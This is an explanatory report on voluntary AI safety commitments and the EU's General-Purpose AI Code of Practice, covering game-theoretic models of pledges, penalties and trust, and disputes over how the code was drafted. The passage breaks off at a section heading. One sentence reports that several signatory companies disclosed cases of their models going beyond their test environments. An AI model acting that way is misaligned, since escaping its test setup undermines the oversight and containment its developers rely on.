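# How Well Voluntary AI Safety Commitments and Jointly Drafted Codes of Practice Work

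## Voluntary commitments and codes of practice explained

In AI policy, a voluntary commitment is a public promise about a company's own conduct that no law requires it to make or keep. A code of practice is a more detailed set of measures, drafted with outside parties, that companies may sign and use to show that they comply with a law. Since 2023, governments have used both to deal with the most capable AI models, which might help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological and chemical weapons. The companies that build these models are called frontier developers, and companies that sign a commitment or code are called signatories.

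The main examples so far are these:

- In July 2023 seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, gave the White House eight promises on testing, security and openness; the full text is in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in an online archive of AI policy documents.
- In May 2024, around a summit in Seoul, 16 organisations undertook to publish policies on severe risks, in a text that the British and South Korean governments announced and that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces.
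- On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the GPAI Code), which independent experts had drafted with companies, civil society and academics under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act.
- On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a two-page accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
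- On 4 December 2026 King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles, general guidelines for "human-centred" AI that Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others helped to develop, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Joining was voluntary in every case, including the GPAI Code. But the AI Act is compulsory, so a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has duties under it whether or not it signs the code. Signing gives the company a ready-made way to show that it meets those duties, and a company that doesn't sign has to show this another way. By contrast, a company that stayed out of the 2023 White House commitments would have had no corresponding duties. These arrangements therefore differ mostly in what backs them, such as the legal duties under the AI Act.

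### Four features that vary separately

These texts differ in who drafts them, how precise they are, who checks that companies keep to them, and what happens if companies don't. The five examples don't fit neatly on a single scale from vague industry statements to detailed, enforceable codes.

| Text | Who drafts | How precise | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | White House and seven companies | Eight general promises, no deadlines | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
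| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies and two governments | One dated task, plus general aims | Nobody named | Nothing stated |
| GPAI Code, 2025 | Independent experts, with companies, academics and civil society | Detailed measures | The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises providers of these models | Possible action under the AI Act, including fines |
| Joint Commitment, 2026 | White House and six companies | Four layers of control, with dates added later | Company teams, an auditor the company hires, a board committee | Nothing stated |
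| Dumfries House Principles, 2026 | Companies, academics, civil society and others | Ten general principles | Nobody named | Nothing stated |

The Dumfries House Principles came out of confidential discussions that the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, ran over about three months. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) lists people from government, academia, civil society and philanthropy among the contributors, alongside the companies. The organisers did not want to prescribe a regulatory system. Despite the fairly wide participation in drafting, the principles have no enforcement mechanism or list of signatories, as Faisal (2026) notes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*.

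A promise is precise if two people who disagree about a company could still agree on whether the company kept it. In 2023 the companies promised to invest in cybersecurity, and almost any spending would count. Their promise in Seoul to publish a document by the next summit, in France, was more precise, because anyone can check whether the document exists. But a precise promise can also be easy to keep. Under another clause of the Seoul text, each company has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

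Under the 2023 commitments, independent experts were to carry out part of the security testing of AI models, but nobody had the job of checking whether the seven companies were keeping their eight promises. The Joint Commitment comes closer to providing such a check because each company must engage an outside auditor or evaluator. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor or evaluator must assess whether the controls "are operating as intended". The intention is presumably the company's own, so an auditor could pass a weak control that works as designed. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

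Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism for the Joint Commitment, which Trump instead called "morally binding". In the table, "Nothing stated" means only that the text itself sets no penalty for a breach. Customers, investors or a court applying some general law might still react to a broken promise. The fines in the European entry are for breaking the Act, not merely for departing from the code.

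Two older terms from the study of regulation also describe these arrangements. Self-regulation means rules that an industry or company writes, applies and checks itself. Co-regulation means rules that an authority and an industry work out together, where the authority has legal powers to back them. The GPAI Code is co-regulation. The Joint Commitment is mostly self-regulation, because the president's signature on it gave no agency any new power. Duball calls it a self-regulatory framework, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Its use of an outside auditor departs slightly from pure self-regulation and probably makes it stronger than the 2023 commitments.

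A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The Seoul text sets out the basic steps. A company sets a threshold, which is a level of risk it would consider intolerable without further safeguards (say, a model that gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon). It tests its models to see how close they come to that threshold. It describes the safeguards that would keep the risk below the threshold, and commits not to develop or deploy the model at all if no safeguards could do so. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. The Seoul commitments are therefore promises to have a policy and follow it, and most of the content is in the policies the companies then write.

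### What "effective" can mean

People who argue about whether these arrangements work are often arguing about different things. At least five outcomes could count as success.

The least demanding test of whether a commitment works is whether companies sign it. Seven did in 2023 and 16 at Seoul, and the British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Signing matters a little, since a company can't break a promise it hasn't made, but it is very easy to do. Nobody formally signed the Dumfries House Principles, so outsiders can't apply even this test to them.

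A second outcome is that companies publish the documents they promised, such as a safety framework, a report on a model's limits, or an account of how they assess risk. Researchers like this measure because they can apply it without access to the company. They can confirm that a document exists and read what it contains, but this doesn't show whether anyone at the company follows it.

The third outcome is a change in what companies do. They might test for longer, bring in outside testers, guard their models better against theft, or hold back a model they would otherwise have released. Outsiders can't see most of this. For example, a company could keep the Seoul promise not to deploy an intolerably risky model without anyone else ever learning that the model existed. It could also ignore the promise for years without consequence, as long as none of its models came near the threshold.

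Most people care most about the fourth outcome, that harm falls, but it is also the hardest to observe, at least for the severe harms that these texts chiefly address. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 per cent a year and that a set of commitments halves it. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 82 per cent without the commitments and about 90 per cent with them. Since a decade without a catastrophe would be likely either way, an observer would learn almost nothing from it about whether the commitments had worked. Smaller incidents happen more often, so there are more to count, but the counts can mislead. Mascellino notes that three signatories of the Joint Commitment had recently disclosed cases in which their models went beyond their test environments. A rise in such disclosures might mean that there were more accidents, or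 that companies had become more candid about them, as the commitments are supposed to encourage.

Finally, an arrangement might give people justified and lasting trust in a company. A good reputation is not enough for this. People need sound reasons to believe the company will behave well, and those reasons must still hold after a change of management or a bad year.

One of these outcomes doesn't necessarily lead to the next. A company may sign and publish without changing anything, while one that refuses to sign may still take great care. A paper that reports that a commitment "worked" because most signatories published a framework has shown success in the second sense, but it may then argue as if it had shown success in the third or fourth.

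### What would have happened anyway

When a signatory behaves well, its promise isn't necessarily the cause. The company might have done the same without promising, because its engineers wanted to, its insurers insisted, or a large customer asked. To know what a commitment achieved, one would have to compare what the company did after signing with what it would have done otherwise. The second can't be observed, which is known as the counterfactual problem.

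The obvious substitute is to compare companies that signed with companies that did not. Here a selection effect gets in the way, meaning a difference between signatories and others that existed before they signed. Companies that are already careful find it cheap to promise care, so they are more likely to sign. The gap that a researcher observes is then the sum of two quantities:

observed gap = effect of signing + gap that would have existed anyway

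Comparing companies that signed a pledge with companies that didn't can overstate the pledge's effect, because some signatories may already have been doing what they pledged. Suppose five of ten developers sign a pledge to let outsiders test their models before release. A year later, four of the five signatories do so, compared with one of the other five, a gap of 60 percentage points. But if three of the signatories and one of the others were already using outside testers a year before the pledge, the gap was 40 points before anyone signed. Only one company changed its behaviour, and it may have done so for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

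The pledge may have changed what more than one company did. Without it, competition might have pushed some of the three careful signatories to drop outside testing, in which case the before-and-after figures understate its effect. A company that never signed might also have started testing out of shame, which would shrink the observed gap between signatories and other companies even though the pledge was doing good. Selection usually makes a commitment look more effective than it is, but these comparisons can also understate its effect.

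Comparing signatories with non-signatories is harder in the real cases than in the invented one. There are few frontier developers, and most of the well-known ones have signed at least one commitment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all joined the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Joint Commitment, which leaves hardly any similar companies to compare them with. The promises also overlap. The Seoul text includes a paragraph of "best practices" that repeats the eight promises of 2023 almost item by item, so a company that hires outside testers in 2025 may be doing so because of either promise, or for another reason. Companies that decline to sign the GPAI Code are still subject to the AI Act, so comparing them with signatories would at best show what the code adds to the law, not what the two achieve together.

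Assessing voluntary commitments also means asking what governments would have done without them. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, it said that it was also preparing an executive order and would pursue legislation. Duball calls the 2026 accord a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. If promises reduce the pressure on lawmakers to act, the proper comparison may be with the law they would otherwise have passed. Companies could then keep every promise and still leave the public less safe than that law would have. The same promises look much better if no law was coming. Whether a law would have passed is usually a political judgement on which reasonable people will differ.

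### Trust and trustworthiness

A company is trustworthy if it is likely to do what it has promised. Trust is other people's belief that it will, so a reckless company with good publicity may be trusted a great deal, and a careful one may not be trusted at all.

The language of the voluntary texts is mostly about trust. One of the headings in the 2023 White House fact sheet is "Earning the Public's Trust". The signatories of the Joint Commitment undertake to develop their technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". The Ditchley Foundation likewise says that one aim of the Dumfries House Principles is to build trust in AI. A company may well seek trust by becoming more trustworthy, but a signing ceremony and a photograph can also raise trust without changing the company's conduct. A survey that found higher public confidence after a signing would therefore not show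 whether that confidence was justified.

The link between the two is evidence that would look different if the company were unreliable. A press release doesn't qualify, because careful and careless companies can issue the same one. An auditor's report might, provided that the auditor can see what goes on inside the company, can publish unfavorable findings, and doesn't expect to lose the client by doing so.

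Under the Seoul text, companies may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. This is sensible, since nobody in 2024 knew what the models of 2026 would be able to do. But confidence in a company's current policy may not carry over to the next version. To trust a company over time, outsiders need some reason to expect it to keep its promises even when doing so hurts its business, such as when a rival is about to release first or investors are impatient. Good character might be enough at some companies, but outsiders can't observe character very well, so they have to look at how likely someone is to notice a breach and how much the breach would harm the company.

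## What mathematical models predict about pledges, penalties and trust

Mathematical models can assign numbers to the chance that someone notices a broken promise and to the company's loss from breaking it. The modeller writes down what each party can do and what it earns in every case, then works out which behaviour would spread. A model can show what would have to be true for a pledge to work, but it can't show that any actual pledge worked, because its results follow from its assumptions.

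Most of the models below come from evolutionary game theory, where players copy others who are doing better and occasionally try something at random, rather than reasoning their way to the best choice.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models AI development as a simple race, and *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to that model. Two developers compete for a prize B, such as the profits from dominating a market. The first to complete W steps of development wins the prize, and if they finish together, they split it.

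In each round, a developer plays safe or unsafe. Playing safe costs c, and the developer advances at speed 1. Playing unsafe avoids that cost and raises the speed to s. Each round brings in a small income, b, which the two developers divide in proportion to their speeds. A developer that always plays unsafe has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

The table gives a developer's average earnings per round if both sides play the same way throughout. The settings are those of the 2021 paper (b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000), with p = 0.6.

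| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer plays safe | B/2W + b/2 − c = 51 | b/(s+1) − c = 0.6 |
| Developer plays unsafe | (1 − p)(sB/W + sb/(s+1)) = 61 | (1 − p)(sB/2W + b/2) = 31 |

Two careful developers earn 51 each, and two careless ones earn 31 each. But a developer that cuts corners against a careful rival earns 61 and leaves the rival with almost nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each developer earns more by cutting corners whatever the other does, but if both do so, they earn less than if both were careful.

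The prize is so large here that b and c hardly matter. Without them, two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when

p > 1 − 1/s

Working out which behaviour spreads takes a different comparison, between what safe and unsafe play earn against a rival that is equally likely to do either. Safe play comes out ahead when

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one.

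For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are about 0.33 and 0.78. The 2019 paper calls the range below 0.33 the innovation zone, where unsafe play spreads and also earns the developers more. The range above 0.78 is the compliance zone, where disaster is so likely that developers choose safety unprompted. The range between the thresholds is the dilemma zone, where unsafe play spreads even though safety is best for all the developers.

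In the upper part of the dilemma zone, where p is above about 0.67, a developer no longer gains by cutting corners when its rival is careful. At p = 0.7, for example, it would earn about 46 by cutting corners and 51 by staying careful. Unsafe play still spreads because a developer does so badly when it is the only careful one. In this range, a pledge that both sides believed would be enough to keep them careful, even with no penalty behind it. In the lower part of the zone, a developer earns more by cutting corners even if its rival is sure to be careful, so believing the pledge isn't enough.

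### Adding a pledge and a penalty

In the 2021 model, developers decide before the race whether to pledge to play safe in every round. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. There are five strategies:

- pledge, keep the promise, and leave punishment to others;
- pledge, keep the promise, and punish a partner that breaks it;
- pledge and then play unsafe;
- refuse to pledge and play unsafe;
- refuse to pledge but play safe anyway.

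Developers that use either of the promise-keeping strategies are careful only when the rival has pledged too. Otherwise they race.

Punishment slows the offender down. It can come from the wronged partner, which also loses some speed by punishing, or from an outside institution such as the EU. In the main institutional case, the penalty reduces the offender's speed by 1, so a developer racing at 1.5 slows to 0.5, half the speed of a careful rival. When an institution punishes, the model leaves out the strategy of punishing a partner. Nobody punishes a developer that refused to pledge, however recklessly it behaves.

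Han and colleagues compared this arrangement with one that punishes all unsafe play. In *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, Han (2022) compares both with a race without sanctions.

| Zone (p when s = 1.5) | No sanctions | Sanctions for all unsafe play | Sanctions only for broken pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation (below 0.33) | Mostly unsafe | Much less unsafe play if punishment is cheap and strong, so developers earn less | Mostly unsafe, by developers that refused to pledge |
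| Dilemma (0.33 to 0.78) | Mostly unsafe | Less unsafe play, but much remains if punishment is weak | Much less unsafe play |
| Compliance (above 0.78) | Mostly safe | Mostly safe | Mostly safe |

In the innovation zone, sanctions on everyone stop developers from taking risks that would have left them better off, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only where the danger is high, but early in a technology's life nobody knows how high it is. With pledges, the regulator doesn't need to know, because developers in a low-risk race decline to sign.

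In the dilemma zone, pledges help careful developers avoid exploitation. A developer that refuses to pledge faces a rival that also races, so it can't take the whole prize by racing against a careful developer. A developer that pledges and cheats is penalized. Most of the improvement comes in the lower part of the zone. At p = 0.75, safe play already prevails when punishment applies to everyone. At high risk, the most common strategy is to refuse the pledge and be careful anyway, so even in the model the number of signatures would be a poor guide to conduct.

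### What the result depends on

Without a penalty, the pledge accomplishes nothing in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At p = 0.6, a developer still earns 61 instead of 51 by breaking its word to a careful partner. Han and colleagues found that cheats can survive even with punishment when it slows the punisher as much as the offender.

Detection matters as much. The model assumes that the partner or the institution always sees a breach. If breaches were detected only some of the time, and a developer caught cheating earned nothing, the chance of getting caught would have to exceed about 16 per cent to make cheating unprofitable on the figures in the table. At p = 0.4, where a successful cheat earns 91, it would have to exceed about 44 per cent. More inspection is needed when the risk to the cheat is lower, because cheating is then more tempting.

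The "voluntary" commitment in the model is therefore closer to an enforced code than to the unenforced White House promises of 2023. Developers can refuse to sign, but those who sign are bound by something like a contract, with a penalty for breaking it.

Joining also appears to be free, since the model has a term for the cost of joining but the settings listed with the results give it no value. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, examines costly joining in a general model that isn't about AI. Players who commit share a fee, and an institution has a fixed budget for encouraging them. Given a large enough budget, rewarding those who keep a commitment produces more cooperation than punishing those who break it. Judging by the payoffs, this is probably because a reward and a fine of equal size create the same incentive to keep a promise, but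 only the reward also makes joining more attractive. Spending part of the budget on rewards for joining raises cooperation further, whichever method the institution uses to secure compliance.

In the race model, companies that refuse to pledge are not punished, whereas the AI Act binds companies whether or not they sign the GPAI Code. The Act is therefore equivalent to a sanction that applies to everyone, and following the code is one way to avoid it. In the model, this would reduce unsafe play by refusers, a benefit in the dilemma zone, but would also discourage some worthwhile risk-taking in the innovation zone. The Act's additional duties for AI models with systemic risk are meant to limit that loss, but they require someone to judge which models pose such risk, and the pledge scheme was meant to make that judgement unnecessary.

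How much the loss matters depends on whose welfare counts. In the model, "best for all" means best for the developers. The 2019 paper also considers disasters that hurt rivals, which leave the zones unchanged, but it doesn't count harm to people outside the race. Suppose each disaster also did outsiders ten times as much harm as the developer suffered by losing its share of the prize. Safe play would then be better for society whenever p exceeded about 3 per cent, instead of 33. Most of the innovation zone would become part of the dilemma zone, and the freedom to refuse would look much less attractive.

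The assumption that developers learn by imitation is also doubtful for the gravest risks. In the simulation, reckless developers tend to earn less, so fewer of the 100 developers imitate them, and this is how the group learns that recklessness is dangerous. There are few real frontier developers, and a catastrophe might leave nobody to learn from it.

The thresholds also hold only for a short race, in which the final prize is much larger than the income from each round. If the race is long enough, the 2019 paper finds that careful developers usually do well without any intervention, and that regulators may even need to encourage risk-taking. A government that relied on the model would need to know roughly how long the race would last.

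### Restraint without an enforcer

Rivals can sometimes restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without government involvement. Unlike the developers in the race model, these firms plan ahead. Each chooses a speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed, g. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. This risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens.

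A firm's profits rise at rate α with its own progress and fall at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh sum up the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and compare it with two cutoffs:

- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and there is no equilibrium in which they keep pace with safety for good;
- between that and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both stable;
- above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable but racing regardless of circumstances isn't.

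In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them. Both firms would prefer joint restraint. But the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival is determined to race, and 0.3448 if it races at once. That small difference is enough to keep the race going.

An unpoliced pledge could plausibly do some good in this middle range. Fudenberg and Koh don't model pledges directly, but each firm's best course depends on what it expects the other to do, and a public promise might change that expectation. The penalty for breaking the promise is that the rival starts racing too. When the hazard to the firms' own profits is low, a promise of lasting restraint won't hold, because either firm gains by breaking it even if the other races in response. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be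 easier if firms also took wider losses to society into account.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a firm keeps a new model internal for six months before its rival sees it, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. A firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond. In the middle range of hazard, firms continue to hold back only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress. Inspection could therefore help even if the inspector had no power to punish.

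### Users, developers and regulators

The race model assumes that an institution punishes whenever it should. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and makes the regulator a player with its own interests. Users decide whether to trust and adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators decide whether to enforce them. The regulators can be public bodies or private audit firms.

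For developers, complying pays if

fine × share of users who trust × share of regulators who enforce > cost of safety

With the paper's usual settings, a fine of 1.5 and a safety cost of 0.5, developers do better by following the rules only if the share of users who trust AI multiplied by the share of regulators who enforce exceeds one third. If 60 per cent of users trust AI and half the regulators enforce, the product is 0.3, so developers do better by ignoring the rules.

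In the basic version of the game, regulators have no reason to enforce the rules, because enforcement costs money and they receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not they enforce. Larger fines on developers don't change this, because they add nothing to the regulators' income. So regulators stop enforcing and developers stop complying. Users still adopt AI if even unsafe AI is of some use to them, and abandon it if unsafe AI does them net harm.

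Alalawi and colleagues model two remedies. In one, the government rewards regulators for each offender they catch. This helps for a while, but once all developers comply, regulators earn no rewards and stop enforcing. Developers then return to unsafe work, which makes enforcement profitable again. For some starting conditions, this cycle repeats indefinitely.

The other remedy is to let users see the regulator's record and adopt AI only if the record is good. A lax regulator then loses its funding along with its users. When all users trust and all developers comply, a regulator that enforces gains its funding minus the cost of enforcement. With funding of 4 and a cost of 0.5, it gains 3.5, and trust, compliance and enforcement can support one another. If enforcement costs 5, however, the regulator loses 1 by enforcing, and the arrangement fails. Users' caution may then only reduce adoption.

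Users need to be able to tell good regulators from bad ones, because otherwise both receive the same income and the bad ones have lower costs. The auditors under the Joint Commitment of 2026 face a similar problem, since the companies they examine choose and pay them. The remedy would work there only if the public could see how thorough each audit was and a company lost business by hiring a lenient auditor.

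Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the same three roles, using OpenAI's GPT-4o in some games and Mistral Large in others. In single-round games, letting users see the regulator's reputation made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and more compliant. It had the opposite effect on the Mistral agents, whose users refused to trust, developers ignored the rules and regulators didn't enforce them. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators cooperated at first and then became less cooperative, while cooperation among the Mistral agents fell and then recovered.

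The two language models faced the same payoffs, so the results reflect the models more than the effects of regulation. They don't refute the argument for visible reputations, but if switching models can reverse a policy's effect, the simulation is a poor guide to what voters or officials would do.

### Trust as checking less often

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, which is a finer measure than whether a user adopts a product once. In its model, a user deals with the same developer over ten rounds, and each check lowers the user's payoff. Some users adopt the product every time without checking, some never adopt it, and some check every round and leave if they find the product unsafe. Others check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row, then check only a quarter of the time, which roughly halves the payoff they lose to checking.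 A fifth group stops adopting after three unsafe rounds and checks only occasionally for improvement.

In one set of simulations, the developer earns 4 from a user who stays, safety costs it 0.5, and the penalty for unsafe work is only 0.1. With a user who never checks, the developer earns 3.5 by being safe and 3.9 by being unsafe. With a user who checks and leaves, unsafe work earns 0.39, because the relationship ends after one round. With these figures, developers do better by being safe once about 12 per cent of users check, even if the rest never do.

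Checking by a few users protects everyone. Once developers behave well, other users benefit without making the effort, so checking declines. In the simulations, safety lasted when checking took little effort. When it took moderate effort, safety rose and fell in cycles, with developers becoming careless whenever users checked less. When it took a lot of effort, users at first trusted developers without checking, developers exploited them, and most users eventually stopped using the technology. Agents that learned from their own experience, instead of copying others, kept developers safe even when checking took more effort, because some of them kept trying it.

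Bashir and colleagues conclude that users should not fully trust AI systems or their makers. In their analysis, however, full trust raises the risk mainly when penalties for unsafe work are weak, as they are under the voluntary commitments. If the penalty exceeds the cost of safety, safe development is stable even when every user trusts completely.

User vigilance also works better against some dangers than others. Customers can check whether a chatbot's answers are accurate, but not whether its developer has guarded it against people who want to build a biological weapon. Even if they learned that it hadn't, satisfied customers might not leave. For the severe risks that most of the commitments address, evaluators with access to the company would have to do the checking, and somebody would have to act on their findings.

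### The threat of law

Companies cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that the frontier developers write their own commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them unilaterally, while competition pushes each developer to lower its standards when a rival does. A defender of pledges can accept these points and still reply that companies have a reason to behave well now if they expect bad behaviour to bring a law they dislike.

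The argument can be put as a simple condition. A company keeps its pledge if

cost of keeping it < rise in the chance of a law if it doesn't × extra cost of that law

Suppose keeping the pledge costs a company $10 million and the law would cost it another $100 million. If the chance of a law is 20 per cent when the industry behaves well and 50 per cent when it doesn't, good behaviour saves the company an expected $30 million, so the pledge is worth keeping. Companies have no such incentive if the law is certain to pass, or certain not to, whatever they do.

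Even a credible threat of a law deters each company less when several share it. If there are six signatories and a breach by one raises the chance of a law only from 20 to 25 per cent, the breach adds $5 million to that company's expected losses but saves it $10 million. Each company may therefore break its promise and hope that the others keep theirs. To prevent this, the signatories would have to discipline one another, or the government would have to threaten only the offender.

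Critics object that pledges can instead delay the law. A government that has just announced a signing can tell voters that it has dealt with the problem, and legislators may turn to other issues. In the example, signing alone might cut the chance of a law to 20 per cent whether or not anyone keeps the promise, which would give companies a strong reason to sign but no reason to comply.

The two sides disagree about whether lawmakers respond to what companies do or only to what they sign. Lawmakers can make the threat of legislation depend on conduct by setting a review date, appointing someone to report on compliance, and preparing a bill that they will pass if the report finds poor compliance. The GPAI Code depends less on such threats because the law behind it is already in force, though companies still have to believe that the AI Office will use its powers.

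In the United States, the threat of regulation has been unsteady. The White House promised an executive order alongside the 2023 commitments and issued it that year. The order required developers of powerful models to share safety information with the government, but that oversight ended when the administration changed, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. President Trump opposes federal legislation, so the signatories of the Joint Commitment have had less to fear from him if they break their word. A threat from Congress or the states could still restrain them, but only if they expected it to outlast an election.

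## Who wrote the texts and what they require

An inspector can tell whether a promise has been broken only if its wording makes clear what would break it, and the wording depends partly on who drafted it. The EU took nearly a year to produce its code and consulted around a thousand people. Governments and companies settled the wording of the White House and Seoul texts between themselves.

### How the EU drafted its code

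MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reprints Article 56 of the AI Act, which requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. Article 56 does not specify who should write them, but the AI Office may invite model developers to take part, and civil society, academics and others "may support the process".

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to write the code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. One of these dealt with assessing such risks, another with reducing them by technical means, and the third with managing them within a company. The chairs of these three groups were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marietje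 Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting online on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included model developers, companies that build products on those models, campaigners and academics. But Marcelin and Apraxine (2025) give nearly 1,400 participants for the first round in *The European Union's AI code of practice*, a briefing for the European Parliament. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a critical report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, gives nearly 400 organisations.

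Most of these people commented on the code but didn't write it. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote each draft, collected comments and revised it. Each working group had about 300 members, according to MediaLaws, and only ten people, chosen beforehand, could speak at a meeting. The rest could answer polls, type questions into a form or fill in a questionnaire afterwards.

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, and participants had two weeks to comment on it. They had nearly four weeks over Christmas to comment on the second, and 19 days for the third, which came out on 11 March 2025. The Commission published the final text on 10 July, after the Act's deadline of 2 May. There was no fourth draft for general comment.

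### Complaints about access

In each round, model developers attended separate workshops with the chairs as well as the general meetings. The European Commission explained in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that these companies were the code's main addressees, and it promised to be transparent about the discussions.

Corporate Europe Observatory found that 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. Its sources said that other participants never received the minutes. Civil society groups had one workshop, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 recalled organisers telling them that only minor changes were still possible. MediaLaws states that civil society had no workshops, which conflicts with van der Geest's account.

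Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. They did outnumber developers, but a developer could question the chairs directly in a small meeting, while a campaigner competed with hundreds of people for a speaking slot.

Ten days before the code was published, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) alleged in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and given them exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director, and Oueslati works at The Future Society, a think tank. The meetings matter more than the workshops because public comment had closed by then, so nobody else could answer what the companies said.

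Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that politicians had come to judge the code's success by whether large companies signed it, which let companies weaken the text by threatening not to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the final version, that it wouldn't sign. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the developers' signatures, and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get them.

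Any voluntary code has this weakness, because the companies it is meant to restrain can refuse to join. The race models described earlier leave out this bargaining because they assume that companies lose nothing by joining. But if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025, Article 56 allowed the Commission to write common rules itself. The Commission could also approve the finished code by an implementing act, a legal measure that would give the code general validity across the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati urged the Commission to rely on these powers rather than make concessions. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government was also pressing the Commission to back down. Refusing concessions would therefore have had political consequences.

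The consultants also drew criticism. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another campaign group, prepared a complaint to the EU's Ombudsman about firms the Commission had hired to support the drafting, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. One of them, Wavestone, had helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and had won a Microsoft partner award. Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings and summarised written comments. This work is less influential than drafting, but summarising hundreds of comments gives a person some say over which ones the chairs notice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

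The chairs gave a milder account of the revisions, saying that in the second draft they had mostly clarified the text, added detail and adjusted the duties to company size. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) described the third draft as more streamlined and responsive to feedback, and reported that the chairs wanted to balance clear commitments with room to adapt. Some participants outside the large companies were also satisfied. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part in all four working groups, states in *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice* that the final text reflects most of its recommendations.

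Companies complained that the code went beyond the law. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft made the same point in lobbying papers. Project DISCO's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, an industry commentary, warned that the third draft could put signatories at a disadvantage. According to Marcelin and Apraxine, some large companies still held this view of the final version, while others welcomed the changes.

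The complaint has some basis. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It doesn't mention the "healthy risk culture" that the code tells companies to promote. But Article 56 says a code should cover "at least" the Act's obligations, and broad duties are of little use to a company until someone spells out how to meet them. A company that thinks the code asks too much can also decline to sign, though it must then persuade the AI Office that its own method of compliance is good enough.

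### Three provisions that changed

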